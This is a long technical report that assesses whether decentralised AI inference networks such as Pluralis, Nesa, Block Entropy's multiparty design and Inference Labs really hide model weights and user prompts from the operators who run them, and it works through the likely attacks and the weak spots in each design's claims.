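To test whether a thief could remove the mismatch by training, the team treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage, applied transforms, and joined layers taken at different times. The stitched model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Training it on web text to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train a new model to that level. Reaching 17 took about 80 percent, so the stolen weights saved a smaller share of the computation when the target was harder. The results were similar for Meta's original weights and for a model the team had trained itself.

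That is good evidence against a thief who stitches the layers together and simply trains the result, but weaker evidence against other attacks. The model can be repaired exactly, without changing any stolen weight, by adding only the 15 missing bridge matrices between the 16 layers. Those matrices contain 63 million numbers, equal to about 5 percent of the model's weight count. A thief could train just those numbers, perhaps using recorded hidden states as examples, but the team reports no test of this.

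The test also made every boundary inconsistent, whereas a thief would have only nine inconsistent boundaries among 80 layers in the ten-way split of Llama 3 70B. The team notes that with only a few inconsistent boundaries, the best learning rate is closer to the one for fine-tuning, but does not report what an attack would require in that case.

Matching perplexity on web text is also a limited definition of "equivalent". Meta's original model scores about 19 on this text (lower is better) after training on up to 9 trillion tokens. A new model trained on 20 billion tokens of the same kind of text scored 17, but it would surely be much worse at most tasks.

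### The odds of holding every stage at once

Long and colleagues argue that a thief who doesn't retrain needs every stage from almost the same moment. Because of the skip connection, stage 4 has to match both stage 3 and stage 5, stage 5 has to match stage 6, and so on down the chain. A thief can convert between neighbouring changes, which allows a window of three. The team estimates the chance of success as follows:

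1. Each stage has R replicas, so a thief with a fraction p of the machines has 3R chances to hold it in a window of three changes. The probability of holding it at least once is about 3pR.
2. The probability of holding all S stages in the same window is about (3pR)^S.
3. T changes contain T − 2 such windows, so the overall probability is about (T − 2)(3pR)^S.

For an attacker with 1 percent of the machines, in a network with 20 stages and five replicas of each, 3pR is 0.15. Changing the shards every 30 seconds makes about a million changes a year, and the attacker's probability of success over that year is roughly 3.5 in 100 billion.

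The result holds only while 3pR stays small, and the team suggests keeping it below 0.2. However, the ranges the team expects allow much higher values. A thief with 1 percent of the machines in a network with 100 replicas would have about a 37 percent chance of holding all 20 stages in any one window. Like most of the team's analysis, the result requires that dishonest operators control very few machines.

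The formula also assumes that the network reassigns machines at every change. If machines keep their stages, as the team recommends, three consecutive changes give a thief one chance at a stage instead of three, so this assumption makes the formula overstate the danger.

### Two copies of one stage

The argument that a thief needs every stage at once has a gap that the paper doesn't discuss. Nobody appears to have published a test of it, so the analysis below relies on reasoning from the paper's equations.

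A thief can leave both stages as copied and put the bridge matrix T between them. In the example, the old stage 3 outputs (1, 3). Multiplying this by T gives (−1.8, 2.6), which is the correct input for the new stage 4. The skip connection inside stage 4 still works because the whole stage was copied at the same time. Stage 5 can come from another day. The thief needs one bridge per boundary and can find each of them separately.

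Two copies of the same stage reveal how its boundaries changed between the copies. While the network is serving a finished model, the transforms are the only thing that alters the weights. If T now stands for all the transforms between times t and t′ together, then V(t′) = V(t)T, and the thief can solve for it:

T = V(t)⁻¹ V(t′)

In the example, V⁻¹ has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). Multiplying it by the new end of stage 3 gives back the T that both operators deleted. The last matrix in a real stage isn't square (28,672 × 8,192 in Llama 3 70B), but a standard substitute for the inverse works if the matrix's columns are linearly independent, which they almost certainly are. The same method recovers the transform at the other boundary from the stage's first matrices.

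The matrix Q in the normalisation step makes this even easier. Because Q is square and training never changes it, two copies reveal the exact transform at the start of the stage, even if training has altered the other weights in the meantime. Collapse, the attack on disguised fine-tuned models, exploits a similar weakness.

This trick links copies of one stage to each other. To link stage 3 to stage 4, the thief still needs to have held both at nearly the same time, but only once, and can do the same for stages 4 and 5 months later. Long and colleagues give a formula for the probability of meeting this easier condition, ((T − 2)(3pR)²)^(S−1). They apply it only to models without skip connections, and concede that the probability is relatively high in practical settings. If the reasoning above is right, the formula applies to transformers as well.

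Keeping machines on fixed stages would not clearly help. The thief would collect pieces more slowly, but each machine would also stay in its stage longer. A machine that spends a month in stage 4 can supply a piece that fits any copy of stage 3 or stage 5 taken during that month.

### Sending the same input twice

Long and colleagues do consider a different way to calculate the bridge matrix. If the same text passes through the network at two times, the hidden states X between two stages differ only by the transforms:

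X(t′) = X(t)T

A thief who held stage 3 at the first time and stage 4 at the second time would have recorded both sides of this equation. With enough varied hidden states, they could solve it for T. The team accepts that this would reduce the excludability ratio to almost zero.

It argues that matching inputs are extremely unlikely to occur by chance, because the network distributes widely varied text randomly across its replicas. It adds that a thief could force a match by also running an earlier stage at both times and sending out the same fake hidden states, but the network could compare each machine's output with its past output and with that of other replicas, and would probably catch the thief before the second attempt.

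Neither reply covers a thief who is also a customer and could send the same ordinary prompts on both days. Every machine would compute correctly, so comparing outputs would not reveal the theft. For Llama 3 70B, the thief needs at least 8,192 tokens with sufficiently different hidden states, which is the length of four 2,048-token prompts. If the network picks one of five replicas at random, the thief can repeat each prompt until it reaches their own machine.

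In a network like Petals, which returns every stage's output to the client, a thief could work out how to connect shards taken at different times by acting as a client, without running a machine in the network.

A network could put random text in front of each prompt so that the hidden states never match exactly. The thief could then average the hidden states over many repeats, because multiplying by T changes the average in the same way as it changes each hidden state. Rounding errors would make the calculation less accurate, particularly in directions where hidden states barely vary, but errors in those directions should also matter least to the model. Nobody seems to have tested this deduction. It applies only to a network that serves customers, but that is when contributors expect to be paid.

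### What the shortcuts would do to the odds

The table shows how long a thief would need for a 50% chance of getting a usable copy. The calculation is for 20 stages, five replicas of each, random reassignment once a day, and shard changes every 30 seconds. "Every stage on one day" is the condition Long and colleagues believe a thief has to meet.

| Thief's share of the machines | Every stage on one day | Each pair of neighbouring stages on one day (uses two copies of a stage) | Each stage on any day (uses repeated prompts) |
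|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10²³ years | 3.8 years | 67 days |
| 5% | 15 billion years | 63 days | 13 days |
| 10% | 108,000 years | 18 days | 6 days |

The last column is the same as for a network that never changes its shards, so if repeated prompts work, Unextractable Protocol Models would add almost no time to the theft. With two copies alone, they would still make a thief with 1 percent of the machines wait about 20 times as long.

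That thief would do better to rent more machines. Holding 5 percent of a 500-machine pool for 63 days takes about 38,000 GPU-hours, roughly 1 percent of the GPU time needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The excludability ratio would be about 0.01 instead of 0.6.

A secret model fine-tuned from a public one looks even less safe, because the secret matrix V, before any transforms, is nearly identical to the public matrix P. One copy of a changed stage is then enough to estimate every transform the network has ever applied at its boundaries, using P⁻¹V(t). If the transforms are orthogonal, replacing each estimate with the nearest orthogonal matrix should remove much of the remaining error.

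An owner could make these attacks harder by running some stages on its own machines, where a thief can't copy them. Changing the shards more often would not help, because both shortcuts reveal the combined effect of any number of changes.

### Has anyone used or attacked the method?

The paper by Long and colleagues passed peer review for the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. No independent critique, replication or attack seems to have appeared publicly since.

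There is no sign of a live network using the method either. The most likely candidate is Pluralis' own training system, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Agora*. Between May and June 2026, it trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. The run took 40 days and used 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The report on the run mentions Unextractable Protocol Models in its introduction as an extension of the approach, but the published settings include no transforms and list AdamW, the optimiser that the method can't handle.

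Pluralis-8B was also far less exposed to shard theft than a fully open network would be. The company ran the first and last of the seven stages alone, so contributors could reach only the 20 middle layers out of 32. An admission server checked newcomers' hardware and software and assigned them to stages. But within those middle layers, nothing stopped a persistent contributor from collecting shards. The five middle stages each held about a fifth of the contributors, so someone who joined ten times and got a random stage each time would have a 52 percent chance of seeing all five. Avraham and colleagues report that 106 of the 208 clients admitted, counted by internet address, came back at least once. (Returning was normal for volunteers, and nothing suggests that any of them was copying weights.)

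Pluralis had the full weights, because it ran machines in all seven stages and saved their weights to cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which may be true of the outside contributors.

The size of the network would also be a problem for the method. Each middle stage had about 15 replicas, and the network had about 100 machines at a time. A thief with one machine would already bring 3pR to about 0.45, more than twice the limit that Long and colleagues suggest.

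It is also unclear how the transforms would work with Agora's compression, which reduces each hidden state from 5,120 numbers to about 51 before it is sent. If the transforms acted on those 51 numbers, a bridge matrix would have only 2,601 entries, and a thief could probably work it out from a very short recording.

Later material from Pluralis doesn't suggest that a deployment is close. A May 2026 version of its *Overview* of Agora lists defences against participants who try to disrupt training as "not yet implemented". *What is Agora?*, which covers the company's runs up to September 2026, lists four papers as the system's research foundations, but not the one on Unextractable Protocol Models.

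## What do Nesa's designs hide, and from whom?

Nesa is a company whose blockchain network pays people to run AI models on their own machines. Its designs are meant to hide users' prompts from these operators, but nobody has proved that the designs do this. They also do little to keep a model's weights from operators, except where trusted hardware runs the model. Nesa's *Why Privacy Matters in Decentralized AI* presents the company's cryptography as a way to use untrusted machines "without ever exposing the input, model, or output". The company's white paper also describes AI tasks as running "trustlessly".

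### What an operator holds under hybrid sharding

Hybrid sharding, the 2024 design by Angione and colleagues, gives each machine one or more consecutive blocks, so for language models it amounts to layer splitting. In their tests, six machines served 32-block models, with about five blocks each. As in any layer split, an operator without trusted hardware can copy the weights of its blocks and record the hidden states.

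The paper's security section mentions that node owners may want to keep their weights confidential, but leaves this out of its two core requirements, which are checking that nodes run the right model and protecting the user's data.

The weights that Nesa does try to protect belong to the operators. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Complete Security and Privacy for AI Inference in Decentralized Systems*, a companion paper from Nesa, assume that each node owns its model or part of one, and that a central server might try to learn the weights. The node can prove to the server that it ran the model correctly by sending a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal the weights. This doesn't protect a laboratory's weights on a stranger's machine, because the node needs the weights to produce the proof. The fastest method the paper cites also takes 15 minutes per token, and Angione and colleagues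 use such proofs only for small private models.

To protect users' data, both papers propose split learning, which keeps the model's first few layers on the user's machine. This protection is weak when the model is public. Angione and colleagues suggest adding noise and accept that it would lower quality, but they don't measure what an operator could still read. Nesa's companion paper recommends split learning only for routine jobs such as checking the weather or filtering spam.

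For medical or financial data, Nesa recommends Sequential Vector Encryption, which randomly transforms the outputs of selected layers. According to Angione and colleagues, the system restores the original hidden states before the next operation. If the next operator's machine restores them, that operator sees the same hidden states as in any layer split, so the transform protects data only in transit. If the user's machine restores them, each protected layer adds a round trip to that machine.

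Trusted hardware is the only part of the design that could hide weights from an operator, and Zhang and colleagues claim that it does. They also say that only high-end graphics cards support it, so Nesa's trusted machines would mostly be ordinary processors. Three of the six machines in the sharding tests used a GTX 1650, a cheap consumer card. In its README, *Run AI models end-to-end encrypted*, Nesa complains that trusted hardware gives administrators "full back-door" access to data. The complaint is odd because Nesa's own design depends on trusted hardware, and it seems overstated because such hardware is meant to keep administrators out.

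### Could an attacker attract more than a random share of stages?

Probably, if the network works as Angione and colleagues intend. Their routing rule fills each place in the chain with the machine A that has the lowest cost:

cost(A) = Σⱼ (Dⱼ/Bⱼ + Lⱼ)^γ + (G/C)^β + (1/(R + 1))^α

The sum covers every machine j already in the chain. D is the amount of data that j would send to A, B is the bandwidth between them and L is the delay. G is A's free graphics capacity, C is its current load, and R is 1 minus its uptime. A genetic algorithm tunes the three exponents.

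The paper says the rule favours machines with spare capacity and high uptime, but with positive exponents the printed formula does the opposite. Suppose one machine has a capacity-to-load ratio of 10 and 99 percent uptime, and another has a ratio of 1 and 50 percent uptime. With α and β both set to 1, those two terms add up to 11.0 for the better machine and 1.7 for the worse one, and the rule picks the worse one because its total is lower. With exponents of −1, the totals are 1.1 and 2.5, so the rule picks the better machine. The mismatch is probably a slip in the paper.

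An attacker can easily make its nodes look attractive under the intended rule. Nodes report their own capacity and usage, so a dishonest node can claim to have a large, idle GPU. Delays are harder to fake, but an attacker can put many machines in one data centre, where the delays between them really are short.

The sum in the formula strongly favours an attacker whose machines are close together. Suppose the attacker already has four of the first five places, its machines are 1 millisecond apart, and all other pairs of machines are 51 milliseconds apart, including the time to send the data. With γ set to 1, a fifth attacker machine adds 51 + 4 × 1 = 55 milliseconds to the sum, while an honest home computer adds 5 × 51 = 255. The network also raises the reliability score of machines that belong to stable, well-connected clusters, and machines in a data-centre rack fit that description well.

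Under random assignment, an attacker with 1 percent of the machines needs 67 periods. If it won 10 percent of the places, it would need only six or seven. At the extreme, one party could win a whole chain at once. But honest operators in data centres would have the same advantages, and Nesa has published no data on who wins stages in its live network.

### Equivariant encryption, step by step

Equivariant encryption (EE) hides a prompt by renumbering the model's vocabulary. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, define it with two equations:

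decrypt(encrypt(p)) = p

decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p)

The first means that the user can recover the original text p. The second means that a supported operation F gives the right answer on scrambled input. Suppose the vocabulary has only four entries, normally numbered A = 1, cat = 2, sat = 3 and on = 4. A request then runs as follows:

1. During a one-time setup, a "secure server" changes the model to fit a secret numbering: A = 3, cat = 1, sat = 4, on = 2.
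2. The user's software converts "A cat sat" to 3, 1, 4 and sends these numbers to the network.
3. The nodes run the changed model, which returns 2.
4. The user's software looks up 2 in the secret list and displays "on".

Reordering the embedding table alone would hide nothing if the model is public, because an operator could match row 3 to the published embedding of "A". The scheme therefore has to disguise the embeddings and later layers too. Buban and colleagues say it does, but they describe the transform only in general terms.

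If their results are exact, as they claim, EE can use only certain transforms. An activation function such as GeLU acts on each number separately, and the only invertible linear transform that passes through it unchanged is a reordering of the numbers. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) fully describes a similar scheme, which rotates the hidden states between layers but only shuffles the numbers inside the feed-forward network. If EE does the same, it relies partly on shuffling, which didn't stop Thomas and colleagues from recovering prompts from public models.

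Buban and colleagues also contradict themselves about how much EE hides. They promise that hidden states never appear in readable form on the server, but elsewhere they explain that EE saves time by encrypting only high-risk layers and leaving complex operations in plaintext. An operator who sees readable hidden states from even one layer of a public model can run the token-by-token search on them.

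EE is fast. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B took 456 seconds with EE and 419 without it, a slowdown of 9 percent. Software that processed 256 requests together showed no slowdown. The Llama model's confidence scores matched the original's almost perfectly (99.999 percent), but the match was only 88 percent for a small sentiment classifier. These tests measure speed and accuracy, which a practical scheme needs, but not secrecy.

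### Who prepares the model and who holds the key?

In Nesa's *Practical Approach*, the documentation page on EE, users decrypt replies with their own private keys. The secret numbering is built into the model, so giving each user a different key would require a separate copy of the model for each one. Each copy of Llama 3 70B would take up 141 gigabytes. One shared key would avoid this, but then any operator who signed up as a customer could read everyone's prompts.

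In Nesa's Llama demonstration, the weights are on Nesa's own server, but the tokenizer, which contains the secret numbering, is publicly available on Hugging Face. This setup can show how the software works, but not that prompts are secret from an operator who can download the same tokenizer.

Preparing the model also requires trust. With a public model, users can do it themselves, as in the scheme by Yukhimchuk and colleagues. With a secret model, they would first need a copy of the weights. The owner could prepare the model instead, but would then know the numbering and could read any prompts it intercepted. A third party would have to be trusted with both the weights and the numbering. Nesa's "secure server" is in that position, so EE is not trustless for anyone who doesn't control that server.

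Nesa's documentation says that parameters stay encrypted from end to end, but the nodes must hold working weights, even if they are disguised. An attacker who collected every transformed shard would need only a matching key, which customers have, to use the model normally. Any customer account would do if customers share a key, but if each has its own, the attacker would have to be assigned the stages that serve its own account. If the secret model is a fine-tuned public one, the attacker may not need a key at all, because comparison with the public weights has repeatedly defeated weight disguises that take little computation.

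### Does Nesa have a proof?

The EE paper contains no proof of privacy. Nesa advertises "mathematically provable correctness and privacy", but the two equations concern correctness. The company bases its privacy claim on the number of ways to renumber a vocabulary, which it puts at 128,000 factorial.

A large number of possible keys doesn't make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the English alphabet with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, yet people can solve it by hand because some letters are much more common than others. An attack on EE would similarly use common tokens and familiar patterns instead of trying every key.

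Buban and colleagues consider attackers who use word frequencies or ask a strong language model to judge whether a guessed decoding makes sense. These attackers search for the right decoding by random sampling or by swapping two tokens at a time. According to the README, Nesa has tested such attacks, but the paper reports no success rates. More importantly, the paper's analysis is mainly about someone who intercepts scrambled token numbers in transit. An operator also has the transformed weights and the hidden states, which would probably help an attacker far more than the token numbers.

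In the README's example, the 15 "encrypted" numbers include 2544 twice, so an observer can see that a token repeats. The first number is 128000, which Llama 3's ordinary tokenizer uses to mark the start of a text, so the scheme apparently leaves at least that number unchanged.

### How similar schemes have fared

No independent security test of EE seems to be public, so the best evidence comes from related schemes. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Nanjing University, 2026) presents AloePri, which, like EE, renumbers the vocabulary and transforms the weights, but also adds random noise to the weights. Without enough noise, an attacker can easily recover the secret numbering by sorting the values in the public and transformed weights and matching them.

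On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, this attack recovered 13.5 percent of tokens at the recommended settings and over 30 percent when Lin and colleagues halved the noise on the embedding table. The noise lowered that model's scores on two general benchmarks by one to two percentage points. Llama's near-perfect match under EE suggests that EE adds less noise than this, so it may be exposed to the same attack. Whether it is depends on transforms that Nesa has not published in detail.

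*AlienLM* (2026), which also gives tokens a secret mapping, reports contrary results. In its tests, frequency analysis recovered less than 0.01 percent of the mapping. An attacker who compared the adapted model's weights with the original's found the right match only 0.11 percent of the time, because many tokens have similar embeddings. But AlienLM adapts the model to its new vocabulary, while Nesa says it can convert a model in seconds without retraining. The results are therefore encouraging for secret vocabularies in general but are weaker evidence about EE's weights.

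Yukhimchuk and colleagues also had some success defending against their own attacks. The right token was among the attacker's ten best guesses at most 1.3 percent of the time, compared with over 35 percent without the rotation. Their users privately fine-tune the model and keep the new embedding table, which makes matching harder. But the team says the method is not cryptographic and doesn't aim to hide a proprietary model. It also warns that an operator can still see repeated tokens, the lengths of hidden states and the distances between them, which would be equally true of EE.

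### Two servers and one prompt

HSS-EE, short for homomorphic secret sharing over encrypted embeddings, adds a second server. In Nesa's *Scalable Private Inference with HSS-EE*, the user's machine looks up the embeddings, applies EE and splits the result into two shares, x = x₁ + x₂. Each server runs the same model on one share, and the user adds the two results to get y = y₁ + y₂.

The sharing applies to the input. Both servers run the model, so the owner of a secret model would have to give its transformed weights to two parties instead of one.

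Adding the results works for a multiplication by known weights, but not for the other steps in a transformer. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1, and the servers hold the shares 3 and −2:

| Step | Correct result | Servers work separately, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number | 2 | 6 + (−4) = 2 |
| Keep only the positive part | 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Multiply the number by itself | 1 | 9 + 4 = 13 |

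Activation functions have the problem in the second row. Attention has the problem in the third row because it multiplies queries by keys, which both come from the user's text. If the servers never communicated, the errors would spread through all the later layers.

Established forms of homomorphic secret sharing solve part of this problem. In the version *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020) describes, the user also sends encrypted inputs and shares of each input multiplied by a secret key. Two servers can then run programs made of additions and multiplications without communicating. The formal security condition in *Silent Guardians* (2026) is that an attacker with limited computing power who controls one server learns nothing about the input. Activation functions and softmax would still need an approximation or another protocol.

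Nesa's page doesn't explain how HSS-EE handles the nonlinear steps. A diagram caption mentions a "broadcasting schedule", which suggests the servers exchange something. If they exchange their shares, each can add them up and see the EE-scrambled hidden state, so the extra protection is gone. If they use a cryptographic protocol, they need many exchanges per layer, and the reported speed is hard to explain outside a data centre. Nesa reports 700 to 850 milliseconds for one token from Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, only 17 fit in 850 milliseconds.

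Nesa claims "information-theoretic security" as long as the servers don't collude. That would be true of the initial shares if the user's machine chose them properly, but Nesa hasn't shown that it holds for the whole computation. If one party ran both servers, it could add the shares together, and only equivariant encryption (EE) would still protect the data.

Nesa's speed comparisons are also inconsistent. According to Nesa, HSS-EE adds about 1.5 times the latency of EE and is 2 to 3 times as fast as multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption. Those methods would then be less than ten times slower than ordinary inference, but Nesa says on its EE page that fully homomorphic encryption is 10,000 to a million times slower.

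That second figure is now out of date too. In November 2026, the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports about two tokens per second on eight data-centre cards, roughly 70 times slower than normal. Bel-0 is a research preview, and it hides conversations but not secret weights. Still, users who want cryptographic protection for their prompts now have a much faster option than Nesa's comparison implies.

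### What is running, and has anyone checked it?

The strongest claim about Nesa's use comes from Billions, a business partner that sells identity checks to the network. Billions' *The First End-to-End Encrypted AI Network Now Has Verified Identity* says that Nesa handles more than 3 million encrypted requests a day and that its miners cannot see what is running. Billions gives no breakdown by model, so the figure could include many requests to small classifiers. Tiger Research, a crypto research firm, repeats Nesa's timings for EE and HSS-EE, but this does not test the security of either method.

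Nesa's public demonstrations are a small sentiment classifier and a Llama model with about a billion weights. They show that software for EE exists, but not that strangers' machines are hosting a secret model. Nesa's website describes another arrangement, in which developers upload a model container, nodes run it with identical settings, and the network compares their results. If the container holds a whole model, every node that runs it has all the weights. It is unclear how many live requests use whole containers, hybrid sharding, EE or HSS-EE.

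Nesa deserves some credit for inviting outsiders to break EE in a contest called "Hack EE", but no results seem to be public, and an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence of security without knowing who tried and what they could see. Nesa still lists the EE paper as a preprint. The company doesn't appear to have answered the objections about nonlinear steps or transformed weights. It argues more generally that renumbering has too many combinations to search, that HSS-EE removes the need to trust a single server, and that users can choose stronger protection for sensitive work.

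### Nesa's claims and what operators see

| Claim | Mechanism | What an operator sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models stay confidential on untrusted nodes | Hybrid sharding | Readable weights of its blocks | False without trusted hardware |
| Private weights stay secret during checks | Zero-knowledge proofs | The weights it runs | Hides an operator's weights from the checker, not an owner's weights from the operator |
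| Users' data stay private | Split learning | Hidden states | Weak, especially with public models |
| Hardware protects data and weights | Trusted hardware | Neither, if the isolation works | Could hide both, but few consumer machines support it |
| Servers never see prompts or replies | EE | Scrambled token numbers, repeated tokens, transformed weights and hidden states | Unproven, with no published attack results |
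| Weights stay encrypted | EE | Transformed weights that still work | Fails if an attacker has all the shards and a matching key |
| No server sees the full input | HSS-EE | One input share and the transformed model | Works for linear steps, unexplained for nonlinear ones, and doesn't hide the weights |
| Nobody has to be trusted | The whole system | Depends on the option | False: the options rely on a secure setup server, servers that don't collude, an honest majority or a hardware maker |

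## Do the privacy claims of other projects match their designs?

When projects promise to keep weights or prompts secret from the machines that do the computing, their designs mostly don't support the claim. Narrower promises, usually that an answer came from the right model, tend to hold up. To judge a claim, a reader needs to know whether it concerns weights, prompts or correct answers, what mechanism is supposed to deliver it, whether that mechanism is running, and what an operator can read in the meantime.

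### One honest server

Secure Multiparty Generative AI, by Shrestha and colleagues, makes an unusually strong claim about weights. The model's owner runs a client that keeps the embedding and output matrices and the first and last layers, while other people's servers hold the layers in between in readable form. The paper says that as long as one server stays honest, "there is no possibility of collusion to reconstruct the entire model".

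Their own test setup is a counterexample. They split the middle of Llama 3.1 8B into two halves, layers 2 to 16 and layers 17 to 31, and ran each half on a group of three servers so that the client could compare the answers. An attacker who controls one server in each group has all 30 middle layers, even if the other four servers are honest. To prevent this, all three servers in at least one group have to be honest.

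The extra servers make theft easier. If each server has a 10 percent chance of working for the attacker, the attacker gets both halves 1 percent of the time with one server per half, and about 7 percent of the time with three. In return, the client can catch wrong answers if most of the servers are honest.

Splitting the model into more groups weakens the claim further. With ten groups instead of two, an entirely honest group would protect only three of the 32 layers. If those were late layers, an attacker could probably skip them or train a substitute from the hidden states recorded on either side.

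The owner doesn't tell the servers which layers they hold, and the servers never contact one another. These measures are unlikely to delay servers that collude for long. The client passes the output of one group to the next, so they can find the order by matching the numbers one server sends with those another receives.

The part of the model that the client keeps does protect the weights. Even if all six servers collude, they lack 1.49 billion of the model's 8.03 billion weights, including the whole first layer. When Huang and colleagues removed the first layer of Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers, the attacker's copy was nearly useless. Keeping the first layer away from every server is therefore a useful precaution, unless the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the attacker can then start with the public model's first layer.

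#### The same claim applied to prompts

Each server sees the hidden states of every prompt it works on, so a single dishonest server can compromise a prompt's privacy even if all the others are honest.

Shrestha and colleagues set a separate condition for prompt privacy, which is that the servers have no access to the embedding model. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't meet it, because anyone can download the whole model. Thomas and colleagues attacked this model and recovered every test prompt from its hidden states at depths up to layer 16, where the second group of servers takes over. Shrestha and colleagues call Llama's hidden states "not easily decipherable" but report no attempt to attack them.

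The claim is more plausible for a secret model. Only authorised people in the owner's organisation can send prompts, so an outside operator would struggle to collect the known text needed to train a decoder, although an employee who also ran a server could collect it.

Images are less private. In tests with Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, the hidden states in later steps showed a blurred but recognisable version of the picture. Shrestha and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

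The client has access to every prompt and reply. A company that served outside customers this way would need to run the client in trusted hardware, as the team proposes, so that the company couldn't read their conversations. The speed tests probably didn't use a secure enclave, because the test client ran on an Nvidia A40 and the team notes that only the newer H100 can work inside one.

Even so, they were slow. One machine generated about 40 tokens per second, while the two-way split generated 1.15 for a 50-token text and 0.71 for a 150-token one, partly because the system sent an updated attention cache over the network for every token. The team worked at Block Entropy, a company that sells access to AI models, and called the method a first step towards deployment on its platform.

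### What a zero-knowledge proof hides, and from whom

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a calculation is correct without showing the private numbers in it. EZKL's *Visibility*, a documentation page for a toolkit that produces such proofs, uses a model with a single weight, c = 3:

z = cx + y

For x = 2 and y = 1, the answer is 7. The verifier gets 2, 1, 7 and the proof, but not the 3. The prover has to know the 3 to do the multiplication.

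In a model this small, the verifier can also work out the weight as (7 − 1) / 2. Real models have far too many weights to solve for from one answer, but their answers still reveal some information about the weights. A proof doesn't add to that information or hide it.

These proofs are useful when the model's owner is the prover. Inference Labs' *Why zk-ML?* describes how an owner could show that a service still runs the model a regulator approved:

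1. The owner publishes a hash of the approved model, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights.
2. For each answer, the owner's machine also produces a proof that the model with this hash gave this output for this input.
3. An auditor checks the proof against the hash, without seeing the weights.

An owner who quietly switched to a cheaper model could no longer produce valid proofs. That is a narrow claim, and it holds.

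It does not apply to networks where a stranger's machine is the prover, because that machine needs the weights. Several machines could in principle produce the proof together under multiparty computation, without any of them having readable weights, but this would bring back the heavy overhead of secret sharing.

Researchers in this field are usually careful to say what is hidden from whom. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that keep a server's parameters "private from the client". In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the provider runs the model and sends the user a proof with the result. That paper covers a version of DeepSeek-V3 with all 671 billion weights. Proofs tend to hide a model's weights but not its architecture. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points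 out that existing schemes for convolutional networks, a common type of image model, reveal the number and order of the layers.

Some proofs of correct inference aren't zero-knowledge. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion weights, but its prototype adds no masking, so a proof may leak information about the weights to the verifier. The paper states this and makes no zero-knowledge claim. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), aimed at commercial language-model services, adds masking. One component of its proof takes about 2 seconds to generate on a graphics card and is 30 kilobytes in size. Such masking protects the weights only from people who receive the proof.

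### Inference Labs

Inference Labs runs subnet 2 of Bittensor, a blockchain network of separate AI markets. Inference Labs promises on its website, under the heading "Model Privacy", that zero-knowledge proofs and fully homomorphic encryption "guarantee confidentiality at scale".

The company promises much less in its technical documentation. Inference Labs' *Intro to Subnet 2* lists three guarantees, all about correctness: that the specified model ran, that it processed the input correctly and that the output is authentic. The operators, called miners, receive the input, run the model and return the answer with a proof, so they can read both the user's data and the model.

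The website describes a slightly different process, in which trusted machines run the model and the miners only produce the proofs. This doesn't keep the data from the miners either. The trusted machines send them a "witness" file for each slice of the model, which contains the inputs, the outputs and the model's internal activations, according to Inference Labs' *Glossary*. In a language model, these activations include the hidden states from which an operator can recover a prompt. The glossary also says that a witness "is typically not revealed". That is true for the verifier, but the miners receive the witness because they are the provers.

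A miner also needs the weights of its slice. *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's proof software checks each multiplication of a weight by an activation separately. Whoever produces the proof therefore needs both the weights and the activations.

#### Slices that the owner keeps

DSperse, the company's framework for slicing models, has the same problem but also offers a way around it. Ivanov, Freiberg and colleagues (2025) write in *DSperse* that model providers who use untrusted nodes want correct execution "without revealing proprietary weights or internal logic". But in their design, each prover node receives a slice of the model and that slice's input.

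They also write a whole inference as

z = F₂(P(F₁(x)))

where F₁ and F₂ are public parts of the model and P is the private part. If the owner runs P on its own machine and proves the result, strangers can run the rest without ever holding a secret weight. Customers get a proof that P ran correctly and don't see its weights either. Ivanov and colleagues note that an attacker could still learn about P from repeated queries.

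Proofs for separate slices don't on their own prove the whole answer. A dishonest coordinator could give slice 3 an input that slice 2 never produced, and both slices' proofs would still pass. Ivanov and colleagues say their system leaves this to other checks, such as audits or repeated computation. The company's glossary now says that DSperse can combine the proofs for several slices into one.

#### What the network can run

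The published tests used models far smaller than language models. Ivanov and colleagues split LeNet-5, an image classifier with about 62,000 weights, into five slices. With one of the two proof systems they tried, memory and disk swap use peaked at about 20 gigabytes when proving the slices, compared with 32 for the whole model.

The largest model that Gold and colleagues completed proofs for had 1.8 million weights. Preparing it, which is necessary only once per model, took 44 minutes on a laptop, and each proof took 27 seconds. A model with 3.2 million weights ran out of memory. Llama 3 70B is about 39,000 times as large as the 1.8-million-weight model. In October 2025, the software also lacked softmax, which standard transformers use in every layer.

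Inference Labs counts more than 300 million proofs and 1,500 miners, but neither number indicates how large the models were. TAO Daily's *JSTprove Goes Live on DSperse and Introduces Verifiable AI Inference*, an article in the Bittensor trade press, reported that JSTprove was producing thousands of proofs per week when it moved to the live network. At that rate, other software must have produced nearly all of the 300 million. The article also says, correctly, that a proof doesn't reveal the weights or inputs, but the miner who made the proof has had access to both.

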